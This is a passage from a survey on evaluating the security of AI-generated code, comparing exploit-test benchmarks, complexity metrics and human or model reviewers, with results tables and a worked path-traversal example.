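Expert-written exploits are scarce, so *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) tested whether language models can write them. The system produced 71 security tests for BaxBench's 28 scenarios, and a manual audit found only one of the tests unsound. The new tests classed more applications as insecure than the experts' tests did, partly because they covered additional CWE entries and more kinds of attack. A model's score on this kind of benchmark therefore depends on how thorough the tests are, even when almost all of them are valid.

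### Coding agents in real projects

Developers also give agents work inside large existing projects. Last Secure Code Benchmark, published in October 2026, tests agents on this kind of work without mentioning security. Wu and colleagues collected 150 scenarios, each with a real vulnerability, its fix, a set of functional tests and a security test. They drew 115 from public CVE records. Five security experts built the other 35, all in Java, from vulnerabilities in their companies' code.

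Each scenario gives three tasks, for 450 in all. In the smallest, the agent fills in the functions that contained the vulnerability, with a median of 94 lines of code missing. In the next, it rewrites the files that contained those functions (median 480 lines), and in the largest it rebuilds a whole section of the project (median 2,480 lines). The agents had no internet access and could take up to 500 steps.

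The public scenarios came with tests, but the experts rejected them because many of the tests inspected the source text, and a program could sometimes pass just by including certain comments. With help from the model Qwen3.8-Max, the experts wrote new tests that attack the running program from outside. As a control, the researchers pasted the lines of the official fix into the vulnerable code as comments, and accepted a security test only if the program still failed it.

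The table gives results for six models. Five ran in Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran in OpenAI's Codex. For the last column, Wu and colleagues repeated the whole benchmark with four of the models and added one sentence to each task, telling the agent to make the code secure.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works and is secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | about 90% | 25.1% | – |
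| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | about 90% | 16.4% | – |

A program can look careful and still be insecure, as one of Kimi-K3's attempts shows. Kimi-K3 had to rewrite a Java class that imports archives of files in YAML, a text format for structured data. It read eleven related files, compiled the project, wrote its own checks and fixed a bug they revealed. The result passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests, because the default YAML loader lets an uploaded file specify which Java classes the program creates objects from. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader and passed both sets of tests.

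The reminder raised the scores of three of the four models by 15 points or more. On CWEval, a similar sentence had changed the secure-pass rates of four 2024 models by less than four points. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the newer models' main scores partly measure whether they address security without being reminded. Even with the reminder, the best model left more than half of the tasks insecure or unfinished. Agents still rarely withheld sensitive data or refused to connect to a forbidden address when no one had told them which data were sensitive or which addresses were forbidden.

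Some features of the design affect the scores. Wu and colleagues favoured difficult cases from the public records, meaning those with longer fixes and larger projects. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba's Qwen team, and Qwen3.8-Max also drafted the task descriptions, although it finished only third. Anthropic's content filter rejected some of Claude Fable 5's attempts, and the benchmark counts a missing result as a failure.

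*Agent Security League*, a leaderboard run by Endor Labs, which sells security tools, gives figures in the same range. Its top security score is 24.0%, achieved by the agent Cursor with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. That combination produced working code in 84.9% of tasks. With the agent Codex, the same model scored 62.6% for function and 22.4% for security, so the choice of agent affected whether the code worked much more than whether it was secure. The leaderboard's tasks differ from those of Last Secure Code Benchmark, and the similarity of the top scores may be a coincidence.

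### Checking the tests themselves

An exploit test is also a program, and a bug in it can produce wrong results for every answer to its task. For A.S.E 2.0, Yu and colleagues checked their tests in several ways and published the results.

Ten security experts began with 1,236 CVE records and kept 488 after removing those they could not reproduce or confine to one region of code. They selected 236 of these for reconstruction, then dropped 41 because the old versions no longer built, 30 because the exploits did not work, and 21 because the vulnerable code was scattered over several places. They turned the remaining 144 CVEs, from 51 open-source projects, into 145 tasks that span seven languages and 28 CWE entries.

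For each task, the experts took the version of the project just before the official fix and removed the code that the fix changed, typically about ten lines. They wrote a description of what the missing code should do, without naming the attack or the defence. The model receives the description and the rest of the file and writes the missing part. As in the upload example, its answer counts as incorrect, correct but exploitable, or secure. If the project does not build or start, the answer counts as unbuildable.

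Before relying on these verdicts, the researchers made six checks.

| What they tested | Result they required | How often they got it |
|---|---|---|
| The original vulnerable version | Works, and the exploit succeeds | 145 of 145 tasks |
| The officially patched version | Works, and the exploit fails | 145 of 145 |
| An alternative secure version | Works, and the exploit fails | 143 of 145 |
| A version that refuses every request | Fails a functional test | 145 of 145 |
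| The same code more than once | Same verdict each time | 145 of 145 |
| Verdicts against a manual audit | Auditor agrees | 95.7% of audited verdicts |

The vulnerable version has to pass the functional tests because otherwise those tests would require the security fix, and no answer could be correct but exploitable. Running the exploit on the patched version shows that it does not succeed against everything. For the third check, a reviewer wrote a different fix before seeing the official one, which guards against a test that accepts only the official fix. This alternative failed on two tasks, but the official patch passes on both, so they are solvable.

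The fourth check is equivalent to running version C. Six tasks initially let such code through, so the researchers strengthened the functional tests for those tasks. They also repaired the start-up scripts of three tasks whose verdicts had varied from run to run. The perfect scores in the table therefore describe the benchmark after these repairs, and a team that skipped the checks would probably have kept the faults. Of the six checks, the audit is the most informative about new code. Chance-corrected agreement was high (kappa 0.90), but about one verdict in 23 still differed from the auditor's.

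Yu and colleagues then measured a baseline in which six models were given only the description and the file with the gap. Averaged over three attempts per task, 56.9% of the answers passed the functional tests, but nearly four-fifths of those were exploitable (44.3% of all answers), which left a secure-pass rate of 12.6%. The models did worst on access control, where 2.0% of answers were secure, compared with 16.2% for memory safety.

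Access to the rest of the project improved functionality more than security. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could explore all the files, produced working code in 74.0% of attempts and secure code in 18.4%. When the researchers instead gave the six models the route that untrusted data takes and the exact parts of the project that enforce its security rules, the secure-pass rate rose from 12.6% to 24.8%.

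All the tasks in A.S.E 2.0 and Last Secure Code Benchmark come from places where human programmers made a mistake serious enough for someone to record or repair, so these rates don't measure the risk in everyday generated code.

The first A.S.E, from 2025, judged security with static rules, while the new version uses exploits. The researchers also ran static queries for the new version. The two sets of results differed on more than a third of the working programs and gave different rankings of the methods being compared.

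### The argument for exploit tests

Advocates of running the code mainly argue that a successful exploit is direct evidence of a vulnerability. If the secret string appears in the reply sent to the visitor, nobody has to judge whether a suspicious line of code could be reached. Santos de Moura and colleagues chose CWEval partly because a static finding cannot show that a weakness has any effect when the program runs.

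BaxBench treats any successful exploit as a guarantee that the application is insecure. That is true only if the effect it tests for is harmful. Hardly anyone would dispute this for a leaked password file, but *AutoBaxBuilder* found that exploits based on exhausting a server's resources were often spurious, both in BaxBench and in its own tests, because they overloaded applications with volumes of data not mentioned in the task description.

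Exploit tests also accept sound fixes that nobody anticipated. Semgrep's pattern rule flags version B despite its check, and CodeQL's result depends on whether its query recognises `commonpath`. The exploit test passes any program that protects the secret, whether it compares paths as version B does, looks the name up in a list of uploaded files, or discards everything before the last slash. Peng and colleagues argue that fixed rules can't model all the different ways of writing the same behaviour, whereas a test of outcomes doesn't need to. In A.S.E 2.0, the exploit tests accepted an independently written fix in 143 of 145 tasks, which supports their argument.

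The same container can check function and security in one run, so a program like version C gets no credit for resisting the attack if it fails the functional check. This matters most where a program can err in either of two directions, as it often can with permissions, by granting too many or too few.

For example, one task in A.S.E 2.0 comes from OpenEMR, a medical records system that let any logged-in user amend a patient's record before the official fix. Some models wrote code that checked only for a login, which did not stop the exploit because the attacker had an account. Others wrote code that required administrator rights, which kept the attacker out but also blocked the clinician in the functional tests. A static rule that looked for any permission check would accept the second kind of code, though no ordinary clinician could use it. Pearce and colleagues had to score their scenarios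 on missing authentication by hand, but here an automatic test could check the code by logging in as two different users.

Repairs carry the same risk, because a change that removes a vulnerability can also remove a feature. Cheng had language models detect and repair vulnerabilities in generated web applications written in PHP, JavaScript and Python. A repair counted as successful only if the application passed both its functional tests and its exploit tests. Repairs were most reliable on single files and least reliable on whole projects. Repeating the cycle of detection, repair and testing improved results in some settings, though the benefit was uneven for whole projects.

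## The case for complexity metrics and the evidence on it

Static analysis and exploit tests check for particular flaws, while complexity metrics are based on the theory that complicated code is more likely to contain flaws of any kind.

### Five ways to count

The simplest metric is lines of code, usually excluding blank lines and comments. The function `read_upload` has four such lines in version A, seven in version B and two in version C.

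Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976, is the number of linearly independent paths through a function. To calculate it, draw the function as a graph with a node for each statement, one more node for the exit, and an edge wherever the program can move from one node to another. With E edges and N nodes, the complexity is

M = E − N + 2

In practice this equals the number of decision points plus one. Version B has six statements and an exit, which make seven nodes. It also has seven edges. Two lead up to the `if`, two leave it, one connects the `with` to the `return`, and two run from the `return` and the `raise` to the exit. Its complexity is therefore M = 7 − 7 + 2 = 2. Version A has four nodes and three edges, and version C has two nodes and one edge, so both have a complexity of 1.

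Halstead volume measures how much a programmer has to write. It divides the code into operators and operands. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, a large comparison of human and generated code, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) count keywords, symbols and punctuation as operators, and names and literal values as operands. If N₁ and N₂ are the total numbers of operators and operands, and η₁ and η₂ are the numbers of different ones, the volume is

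V = (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(η₁ + η₂)

Version A contains 34 of these elements, 20 of them different, so its volume is 34 × log₂ 20, or about 147.

The maintainability index combines the three metrics above. Microsoft's variant runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better. With L for lines of code,

MI = max(0, (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 M − 16.2 ln L) × 100 ÷ 171)

Length affects the index far more than branching does. Doubling the number of lines lowers the index by 6.6 points even if nothing else changes, while one more branch lowers it by 0.13.

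Cognitive complexity, introduced by SonarSource, the company behind SonarQube, is meant to reflect how hard code is to read. Its main part is

C = Σ (1 + dᵢ)

where the sum runs over the branches, loops and exception handlers, and dᵢ is the number of other such structures around each one. Smaller rules cover details such as `else` branches and mixed logical operators. Three `if` statements in a row score 3, whereas three nested inside each other score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. The cyclomatic complexity is 4 in both cases.

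The table applies all five metrics to the upload function.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Insecure | Secure | Secure, but does nothing |
| Lines of code | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Halstead volume | 147 | 353 | 35 |
| Maintainability index (higher is better) | 72 | 63 | 82 |
| Cognitive complexity | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Version B scores worst on every metric, because the check that makes it secure adds a branch and several lines. A limit on any of these metrics that excludes version A also excludes version B. All three versions meet a lenient limit. Tihanyi and colleagues note that NIST recommends a maximum cyclomatic complexity of 10 per function.

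### Why people use them

Advocates of complexity metrics argue that complexity makes mistakes easier to make and harder to find. Someone reviewing a function with twenty decisions has to remember which conditions hold at each line, and a tester has to find inputs that reach each branch. Advocates don't claim that a branch count can reveal a specific flaw such as path traversal.

Cyclomatic complexity also gives a rough idea of how many tests a function needs, since M well-chosen tests can cover a full set of independent paths. For version B, one test requests a file inside the upload folder and another requests a file outside it. If a function needs twenty such tests and its developers wrote three, a flaw could easily remain on an untested path.

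The metrics are also easy to apply because they don't require an exploit, a working build or a list of known weaknesses. They can therefore draw attention to code with flaws that no rule describes. The free tool lizard, which Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) used in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, extracts basic structural measurements from code in 23 programming languages.

The empirical case comes mostly from large projects written by people. Researchers calculate metrics for each file in a project and use the project's record of security fixes to identify the vulnerable ones. They fit a statistical model to some of the files and test whether it can pick out the vulnerable ones among the rest. Yonghee Shin and Laurie Williams studied the link between complexity and vulnerabilities in 2008. In 2011, Shin and colleagues published a larger study of Firefox and the Linux kernel that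 also measured how often the code had changed and how developers had worked on it.

LEOPARD, a system from 2019, applies metrics to individual functions. It groups functions of similar complexity, then ranks the functions within each group by other metrics, such as measures of pointer use. This keeps the longest functions from filling the top of the list.

This line of research found that metrics help predict which parts of a large project contain vulnerabilities. A security team with time to read only some of the files can use them to pick a better starting point than a random selection.

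### The size objection

Critics object that complexity metrics mostly measure size. A long file has more room for mistakes than a short one and usually has more branches, so the number of flaws could rise with the number of branches even if branching caused none of them.

Improta and colleagues tested this on 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C from open-source projects, and on versions of the same functions generated by three language models. Each model wrote its version from the function's signature and docstring, a short description of what the function does. The researchers counted security findings with Semgrep and general defects with other static analysers.

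In the human-written Java code, cyclomatic complexity and the number of general defects had a rank correlation of about 0.49. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the samples in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.) The correlation between lines of code and defects was higher, at 0.55. A partial correlation estimates how much of the link between complexity x and defects y remains once length z is held constant:

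ρ(x, y | z) = (ρxy − ρxz × ρyz) ÷ √((1 − ρxz²) × (1 − ρyz²))

If complexity and length correlate at 0.76, for example, the formula reduces the correlation of 0.49 to 0.13, the adjusted value Improta and colleagues report. The adjusted correlation was 0.05 for Halstead volume, and the correlation for the maintainability index went from −0.51 to −0.01 after adjustment.

Even the remaining 0.13 may be partly circular, because one rule in PMD, the study's Java analyser, reports high cyclomatic complexity itself as a defect. That rule produced 15,435 of the 202,129 defects in the human-written Java code.

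The metrics were also only weakly linked to security. After adjustment for length, no metric's correlation with the number of Semgrep findings exceeded 0.21 in either direction, for any author or language. The same held for high-severity findings alone. A correlation of 0.21 accounts for about 4% of the variation in the ranks.

An advocate could fairly defend vulnerability prediction on the grounds that size is itself a useful warning. A team deciding which files to read first can use the signal whether it comes from length or from branching. But this defence implies that a line count would do nearly as well, which leaves little reason to calculate the more elaborate metrics.

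### Human and generated functions compared

Complexity does not appear to be a good guide to security in the comparison by Improta and colleagues, because the authors who write the simplest code do not have the fewest security findings. Each cell in the table gives the average cyclomatic complexity of an author's functions, followed by the share of functions in which Semgrep reported at least one security problem.

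| Author | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human developers | 4.0; 5.6% | 3.7; 3.0% | 6.0; 8.9% |
| OpenAI models | 2.5; 8.0% | 2.5; 8.2% | 4.7; 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 2.2; 8.0% | 2.1; 19.6% | 2.0; 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 2.7; 5.7% | 2.1; 6.1% | 3.2; 6.7% |

The OpenAI model was GPT-3.5-turbo for Python and Java and gpt-oss-20B for C. In Python and Java, all three models wrote simpler code than the human developers, but Semgrep flagged more of the models' code. Among the Java functions, DeepSeek-Coder's had the lowest complexity and by far the most findings.

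The results for C are mixed. Qwen2.5-Coder was below the human developers on both measures, but about 16% of its C functions were empty or impossible to parse, and Semgrep cannot find problems in code it cannot parse. The human-written C code also had more high-severity findings than any model's, mostly because of buffer overflows.

Improta and colleagues think the generated functions are shorter probably because they do less. They suggest that the models leave out error handling, unusual cases and input validation, which often keep a program secure. Version A is simpler than version B for this reason.

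The models' code also scored higher than the human developers' code on the maintainability index, averaging 68 in Python compared with 61, with similar gaps in Java and C. Improta and colleagues do not treat this as a sign of quality, because the formula gives short functions higher scores.

The security figures all come from Semgrep findings that nobody confirmed by attack, and some of the findings are fairly mild. In DeepSeek-Coder's Java code, 62% of the findings concern sensitive data in log files or leftover debugging code. That code still had about eleven times as many high-severity findings as the human-written Java code.

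The 2025 study by Cotroneo and colleagues is an earlier version of the same work, covering only Python and Java. Its conclusions are similar and its counts of flagged functions are identical, so the two papers are one piece of evidence. Some complexity values changed between them. Qwen2.5-Coder's Python functions, for instance, had an average complexity of 1.84 in the first paper and 2.71 in the second, though the human-written functions were the most complex in both.

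Code from newer models may no longer be so short, but scanners can still flag it more often than human code. Improta and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, 600 tasks on which the earlier models had tended to produce flawed code. On average, its functions were 99% as long as the human ones in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C. Semgrep flagged 30% of its answers and 23% of the human ones. The difference was clear in Python (28% against 15.5%), borderline in C and not statistically significant in Java.

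### Complexity across nine models

Tihanyi and colleagues calculated the average cyclomatic complexity of the C programs they had checked with ESBMC. They write that complexity and length cannot directly show whether code is vulnerable, but that higher complexity can make vulnerabilities more likely. The table ranks the nine models by the average complexity of their programs. The third column gives the share of all programs in which ESBMC found an error, and the fourth gives the share after excluding programs on which it timed out or failed.

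| Model | Average complexity | Error found, all programs | Error found, programs with a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon2-11B | 6.34 | 63% | 86% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 6.07 | 65% | 90% |
| Gemma-7B | 5.25 | 67% | 85% |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 4.56 | 64% | 87% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 4.54 | 53% | 77% |
| Falcon-180B | 4.38 | 62% | 91% |
| Llama2-13B | 4.12 | 51% | 81% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.84 | 62% | 88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.40 | 57% | 93% |

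The third column has a rank correlation of 0.67 with complexity, which gives some support to the link, although a value that high could arise by chance with only nine models. The fourth column's correlation is −0.30, so the direction of the link depends on how the evaluator treats timeouts.

GPT-4o-mini accounts for much of this reversal. Its programs had the lowest average complexity, but they were also the longest and had the largest share of timeouts. Tihanyi and colleagues take this as support for a common criticism among practitioners that cyclomatic complexity misses much of what makes a program complicated.

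Averages like these also can't show whether any one model's errors are in its more complex programs. That requires comparing programs by the same model.

### Patches to real projects

Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) compared patches written by Meta's Llama 3.3 with developers' fixes for the same problems. They used SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports from Python projects on GitHub, each paired with the developers' fix. Llama wrote patches for about 21,000 of these reports. The researchers ran three static analysers on the files before and after each patch and kept the new findings in files that at least two of the tools had flagged. One researcher then inspected every remaining finding by hand. This left 135 vulnerabilities in Llama's patches and 12 in the developers' fixes.

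The vulnerable patches were no more complex than the rest. Functions in the files they touched had an average cyclomatic complexity of 2.88, compared with 3.02 for all of Llama's patches, and chance easily explains the difference (p = 0.88). However, the averages cover every function in a modified file, so one complicated new function among dozens of old ones would barely raise them.

The results for length did not match the theory's prediction either. Llama's vulnerable patches contained fewer lines of Python on average, 1,740 compared with 2,218. The model had to write out complete files, so these figures partly reflect how long the existing files were.

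The number of files added or changed was a better signal. Vulnerable patches added or changed 1.72 files on average, compared with 1.25 for all patches, a statistically significant but small difference.

Sajadi and colleagues also examined patches from several coding agents. AutoCodeRover's vulnerable patches had an average complexity of 7.4, compared with 4.3 for all its patches. Based on this, Sajadi and colleagues suggest that unusually high complexity could help reviewers decide what to check first. But AutoCodeRover had only three vulnerable patches, and SWE-agent's four vulnerable patches were less complex than its average patch.

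The study also tested characteristics of whole projects. The number of Python files in a project, a rough measure of its size and complexity, was not significantly correlated with the number of vulnerabilities that Llama introduced (rank correlation 0.14, p = 0.36). The results for GPT-5.4 nano and the agents were not significant either.

### Why a correlation is not a verdict

Even if complexity predicted vulnerable files well, it would be a poor way to judge a single piece of generated code. In an invented example, a project has 1,000 files, 30 of them vulnerable, and a model based on complexity flags 24 of the vulnerable files and 194 of the 970 secure ones. A security team that reads the 218 flagged files covers 22% of the project and reaches 80% of the vulnerable files, which is a good use of its time. But only 11% of the flagged files are vulnerable, so an automatic gate that rejected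 every flagged file would reject about eight secure files for every vulnerable one.

The files in a project also do different jobs. A file that parses network messages is longer and has more branches than one that defines a few constants, and it is more exposed to attack because it handles untrusted data. Comparing the two helps show which jobs are risky. When several models answer the same task, the job is the same, so much of the difference in complexity comes from how each model did it.

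Within one task, more complex code can even be more secure, because security checks add branches. The ten answers in the upload example include five copies of version A, three of version B and two of version C. A gate that allows a cyclomatic complexity of at most 1 rejects all three copies of version B, the only version that is neither exploitable nor useless, and accepts the other seven answers.

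Requiring a minimum complexity instead doesn't solve the problem. A minimum of 2 would select exactly the three copies of version B, but version A would also qualify if the model added an `if` that checked only whether the file name was empty.

### Where the metrics are useful

Size metrics can detect answers that contain almost no code. CQBench, the source of the 600 tasks for Claude Opus 4.8, requires an answer to reach at least 10% of the human version's line count or 10% of its Halstead volume. Improta and colleagues, who built the benchmark, added this rule to keep a model from earning a clean result with an empty function. They describe it as a safeguard against degenerate answers, not as evidence that the code is correct.

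The gate works best when the human version is long. The average human-written C function in the study has 26 lines and a volume of about 1,030, so a stub the size of version C would fail on both measures. If version B were the human version, version C would have just under 10% of its volume but 29% of its line count, and would pass. Evaluators who have a functional test don't need the gate for this purpose, since version C fails the test regardless of length.

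The metrics also help evaluators compare models more fairly. If one model answers mostly short tasks and another mostly long ones, evaluators can group the tasks by size before comparing security scores. The size should come from the task, such as the length of the reference solution or of the code the model has to replace. Grouping by the length of the answers would compare version B mainly with other long answers, and could hide the fact that another model's answer was shorter because it left out the check.

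Another way to allow for program length is to count errors per line. In the study by Tihanyi and colleagues, Mistral-7B had the fewest errors per program, at 3.07. GPT-4o-mini wrote longer programs and had the fewest errors per line, about one in every 61 lines, while Gemma-7B had one in every 23. A model can lower its rate per line by adding harmless code, so it makes sense to publish both figures.

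The last use of complexity metrics is to decide how much review and testing a change needs. Cyclomatic complexity gives testers a rough minimum number of paths to try, and an unusually large patch deserves a closer look whatever its other properties. One patch by the agent OpenHands, for example, was more than 500,000 lines long. The three problem reports on which OpenHands did worst accounted for 35 of its 44 confirmed vulnerabilities.

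However, complexity should not be the only basis for choosing what to review. Improta and colleagues advise reviewers of generated code to look for missing validation, unhandled edge cases, unchecked return values and hard-coded values. Leaving out a check makes a function shorter and simpler, so a reviewer who started with the most complex functions would reach version A after version B.

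## The case for a human or model reviewer

Some flaws escape both static rules and prepared exploits because finding them requires understanding what the program is supposed to guarantee. This is the main argument for having a person or a second language model review the code.

### Checks that do not work

Suppose the model writes another version of the upload function, version D, which also handles file names with encoded characters, such as `%20` for a space:

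```python
from urllib.parse import unquote

def read_upload(name):
    root = os.path.realpath(UPLOADS)
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(root, name))
    if os.path.commonpath([root, path]) != root:
        raise PermissionError("outside the upload folder")
    with open(unquote(path), "rb") as f:
        return f.read()
```

The check is the same as in version B, but the function decodes the name after the check. If the function receives the name `%2e%2e%2fsecret.txt`, the path appears to lie inside the upload folder and passes the check. `unquote` then turns `%2e%2e%2f` into `../`, and the server returns `secret.txt` from the folder above.

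A taint query that accepts `commonpath` as a sanitising check would report nothing. The exploit test for the upload task would find nothing either, because its only inputs are `../secret.txt` and an absolute path, and the check blocks both. A careful reader could notice that the path the function checks isn't the path it opens.

A reviewer can also consider facts that are not in the code, such as whether the uploads are private. A reviewer who knows they are private can see that version B lacks an authorization check.

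### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI made a similar case in March 2026 for Codex Security, its agent for finding vulnerabilities in code repositories. In *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (SAST stands for static application security testing), OpenAI argues that the hardest vulnerabilities usually arise where code appears to enforce a security check but the check does not guarantee what the system relies on.

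In OpenAI's example, which has the same mistake as version D, a web application checks a redirect address against a list of permitted addresses, decodes it, and then sends the visitor there. A static analyser can trace the address through all three steps, but it usually can't determine whether the check still limits the address after decoding. OpenAI also cites a real case, CVE-2024-29041, in which malformed addresses could bypass common checks in applications built on the web framework Express. Other flaws, such as a user skipping a required step in a workflow, may involve no dangerous data flow.

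Codex Security does not start from a static-analysis report. OpenAI worries that such a report would steer the agent towards places the tool had already searched. It could also pass on the tool's assumptions about which checks work, so that the agent confirms or dismisses findings instead of investigating. Finally, developers would find it harder to tell what the agent had discovered by itself.

OpenAI's argument is limited because it describes the company's own product, gives no error rates, and concerns finding flaws in repositories, not scoring generated functions. OpenAI also accepts that static analysis is good at enforcing coding standards and catching known patterns. Besides reading code, Codex Security writes small fuzzers, uses a constraint solver and, where possible, runs the code in an isolated environment to test suspected flaws.

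In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how a static tool's conclusions affect a model reviewer. They used C and C++ functions from before and after security fixes, and attached notes from an analyser they had built. Some notes were true, while others falsely claimed that a missing check existed or that an existing check was missing.

Showing the models all the true notes raised accuracy by only two percentage points, which could be chance. A false assurance had a larger effect. It lowered the share of vulnerable functions that deepseek-chat detected from 75% to 64%, and four of seven models in a follow-up lost 13 to 19 points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. With deepseek-chat, they raised accuracy on the fixed functions from 67% to 79%, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

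These results support OpenAI's concern about inherited assumptions, but mainly where a tool wrongly reports that code is safe. Most static reports consist of alarms, which did little harm here. Liu and Gao found a partial remedy for false assurances, which was to have the model verify each note in a separate step. This raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, but the gain for a second model was smaller and not significant. Because each model was given one function at a time, the experiment can't show whether a report would narrow an agent's search of a whole repository.

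### How to set up a model judge

A model judge needs at least a prompt, the code and a fixed format for the answer. Mou, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?*, built a judge called VC-Judge for their benchmark CoV-Eval. The benchmark's code-completion tasks are the 54 unfinished programs from Pearce and colleagues' Copilot study and 270 more complex variants that GPT-4o wrote.

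Each task comes with one CWE entry, and Mou and colleagues ask the judge model only whether the code contains that weakness. They tell the model to act as an experienced vulnerability analyst, warn it that such analysis tends to find too many vulnerabilities, and request a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". They chose this narrow question because earlier research had found that models often misjudge code when they have to identify the weakness themselves.

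They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B, which means they trained it further on examples of the task. The examples came from 216 generated programs that master's students had labelled, 531 programs from the Copilot study, and 4,486 from BigVul, a collection of C and C++ code with known vulnerabilities and fixes. They used most of these programs as exercises in judging, classifying and repairing code, which made 14,952 training examples in all.

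The table shows how often each evaluator agreed with the human labels. Three computer science master's students produced the labels by majority vote, and a doctoral student decided the cases where all three disagreed.

| Evaluator | Original tasks | More complex tasks | Repaired programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC-Judge | 78% | 74% | 78% |
| Llama 3 8B without fine-tuning | 57% | 68% | 58% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76% | 72% | 72% |
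| GPT-4o | 75% | 71% | 70% |
| CodeQL | 63% | 71% | 56% |

Fine-tuning raised agreement by about 20 points on the original tasks and the repaired programs, but by only 6 on the more complex tasks. The larger gains may be inflated. The percentages for the original tasks fit a test set of 216 programs, the same number that the students labelled for training, so the judge may have been tested on its training data. The repaired programs are attempts to fix code that was also in the training data.

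The prompt also affects a model reviewer's judgments. When Mou and colleagues added two worked examples to it, GPT-4o's agreement on the original tasks rose to 78%, level with VC-Judge, but the unmodified Llama model's fell to 50%.

Asking about a single CWE entry makes the judge's job easier but hides other flaws. When Mou and colleagues inspected a sample of the generated programs by hand, about 8.3% contained types of weakness not anticipated in the task, which the judge would ignore.

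Some evaluators ask several models and combine their answers. In *RealSec-bench*, each model on a panel receives a static-analysis alert with the generated code and gives a score from 0 for safe to 1 for a confirmed vulnerability. A final judge then reviews the scores with more of the surrounding source code. A panel can reduce the effect of random differences between answers, but it can't correct an error that all its members make. Because the *RealSec-bench* panel only reviews alerts, it also can't catch a flaw that the static tool missed.

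A small model can serve as the judge. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) uses a fine-tuned model about a thirteenth the size of VC-Judge. That model outperformed two static tools on 142 generated Python programs labeled by humans.

### False alarms

The main evidence against model judges is that they flag too much secure code. Dai and colleagues asked two general-purpose models to judge generated Python code and manually checked a sample. They tabulated 42 cases, 21 insecure and 21 secure. Llama 3.3 70B flagged all 42, so its verdicts did not distinguish secure code from insecure code. Qwen2.5 72B caught 20 of the insecure programs but also flagged 18 of the secure ones, a precision of 53%. The static analysers in the study instead missed more than half of the insecure programs.

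Qwen flagged one program for leaking sensitive information through its log, although the program did no logging. Dai and colleagues excluded both judges from their final scores because of the false alarms.

Both models date from 2024, but newer ones have the same tendency. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) found false-positive rates between 15% and 46% when leading general-purpose models judged single functions. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged about 65% of the samples and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 60%. A specialised security model had a false-positive rate of 9.7%, though the paper was written to argue for such models.

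Amazon Web Services built a harder test, the Deception Benchmark, which it describes in *The state of AI for security*. The benchmark has 14,822 samples in 16 programming languages, and 9,695 of those samples count towards the score. About half of the scored samples are vulnerable. The others look risky but contain a defence that works, such as a database query that handles user input safely. In 2,707 of the scored samples, whether the code is vulnerable depends on how it is deployed, because a network rule, for example, may block an attack that the code alone would allow.

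AWS tested 12 models with a direct prompt and with a "proof-of-exploit" prompt, which presumably requires the model to show how an attack would work. The table gives results for five of the models.

| Model | Secure code flagged, direct | Insecure code missed, direct | Secure code flagged, proof-of-exploit | Insecure code missed, proof-of-exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |
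| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 0.1% | 42.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |
| Mistral Large | 99.0% | 0.0% | 49.3% | 20.6% |

With the direct prompt, four of these five models missed almost no vulnerabilities but flagged more than 80% of the secure code. The fifth, Claude Opus 5, flagged much less secure code and missed slightly more vulnerabilities. The other prompt reduced false alarms for every model but made each one miss more vulnerabilities. No model kept both error rates below 10%, which AWS considers the minimum standard for production use.

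These rates are probably too pessimistic for ordinary generated code, because AWS tested each sample on leading models while building the benchmark and dropped or hardened those that the models judged easily. But a judge of generated code also has to recognise working defences. If it flags version B along with version A, it can't reward a model for writing the check.

False alarms can also distort a model's overall score. Suppose Claude Opus 5, with the direct prompt, made errors at the same rates on ordinary code samples, 20% of which were insecure. It would flag 52% of the samples, and only 36% of the flagged samples would be insecure.

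*Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) used CodeQL and GPT-4o to assess seven assistants' answers to 81 Python prompts, and reports that at least 73% of the answers were vulnerable. Part of that 73% could be false alarms, because GPT-4o passed about 13 percentage points fewer programs than the human reviewers did on the original CoV-Eval tasks.

Making a model reason for longer doesn't necessarily help. In Liu and Gao's tests of a DeepSeek model without notes, turning on its reasoning mode raised its detection of vulnerable functions from 45% to 78%, but also raised the share of fixed functions it flagged from about 27% to 64%. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) similarly found that models judging whether code works often rejected correct programs, and that more elaborate prompts made this worse.

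The Deception Benchmark allows each model only one response, so it doesn't measure systems that can use tools or test their conclusions. AWS doubts that extra rounds of reading would solve the problem. A working exploit confirms that code is vulnerable, but nothing comparable confirms that code is safe, so another reading mostly repeats the same judgement.

### Narrower questions

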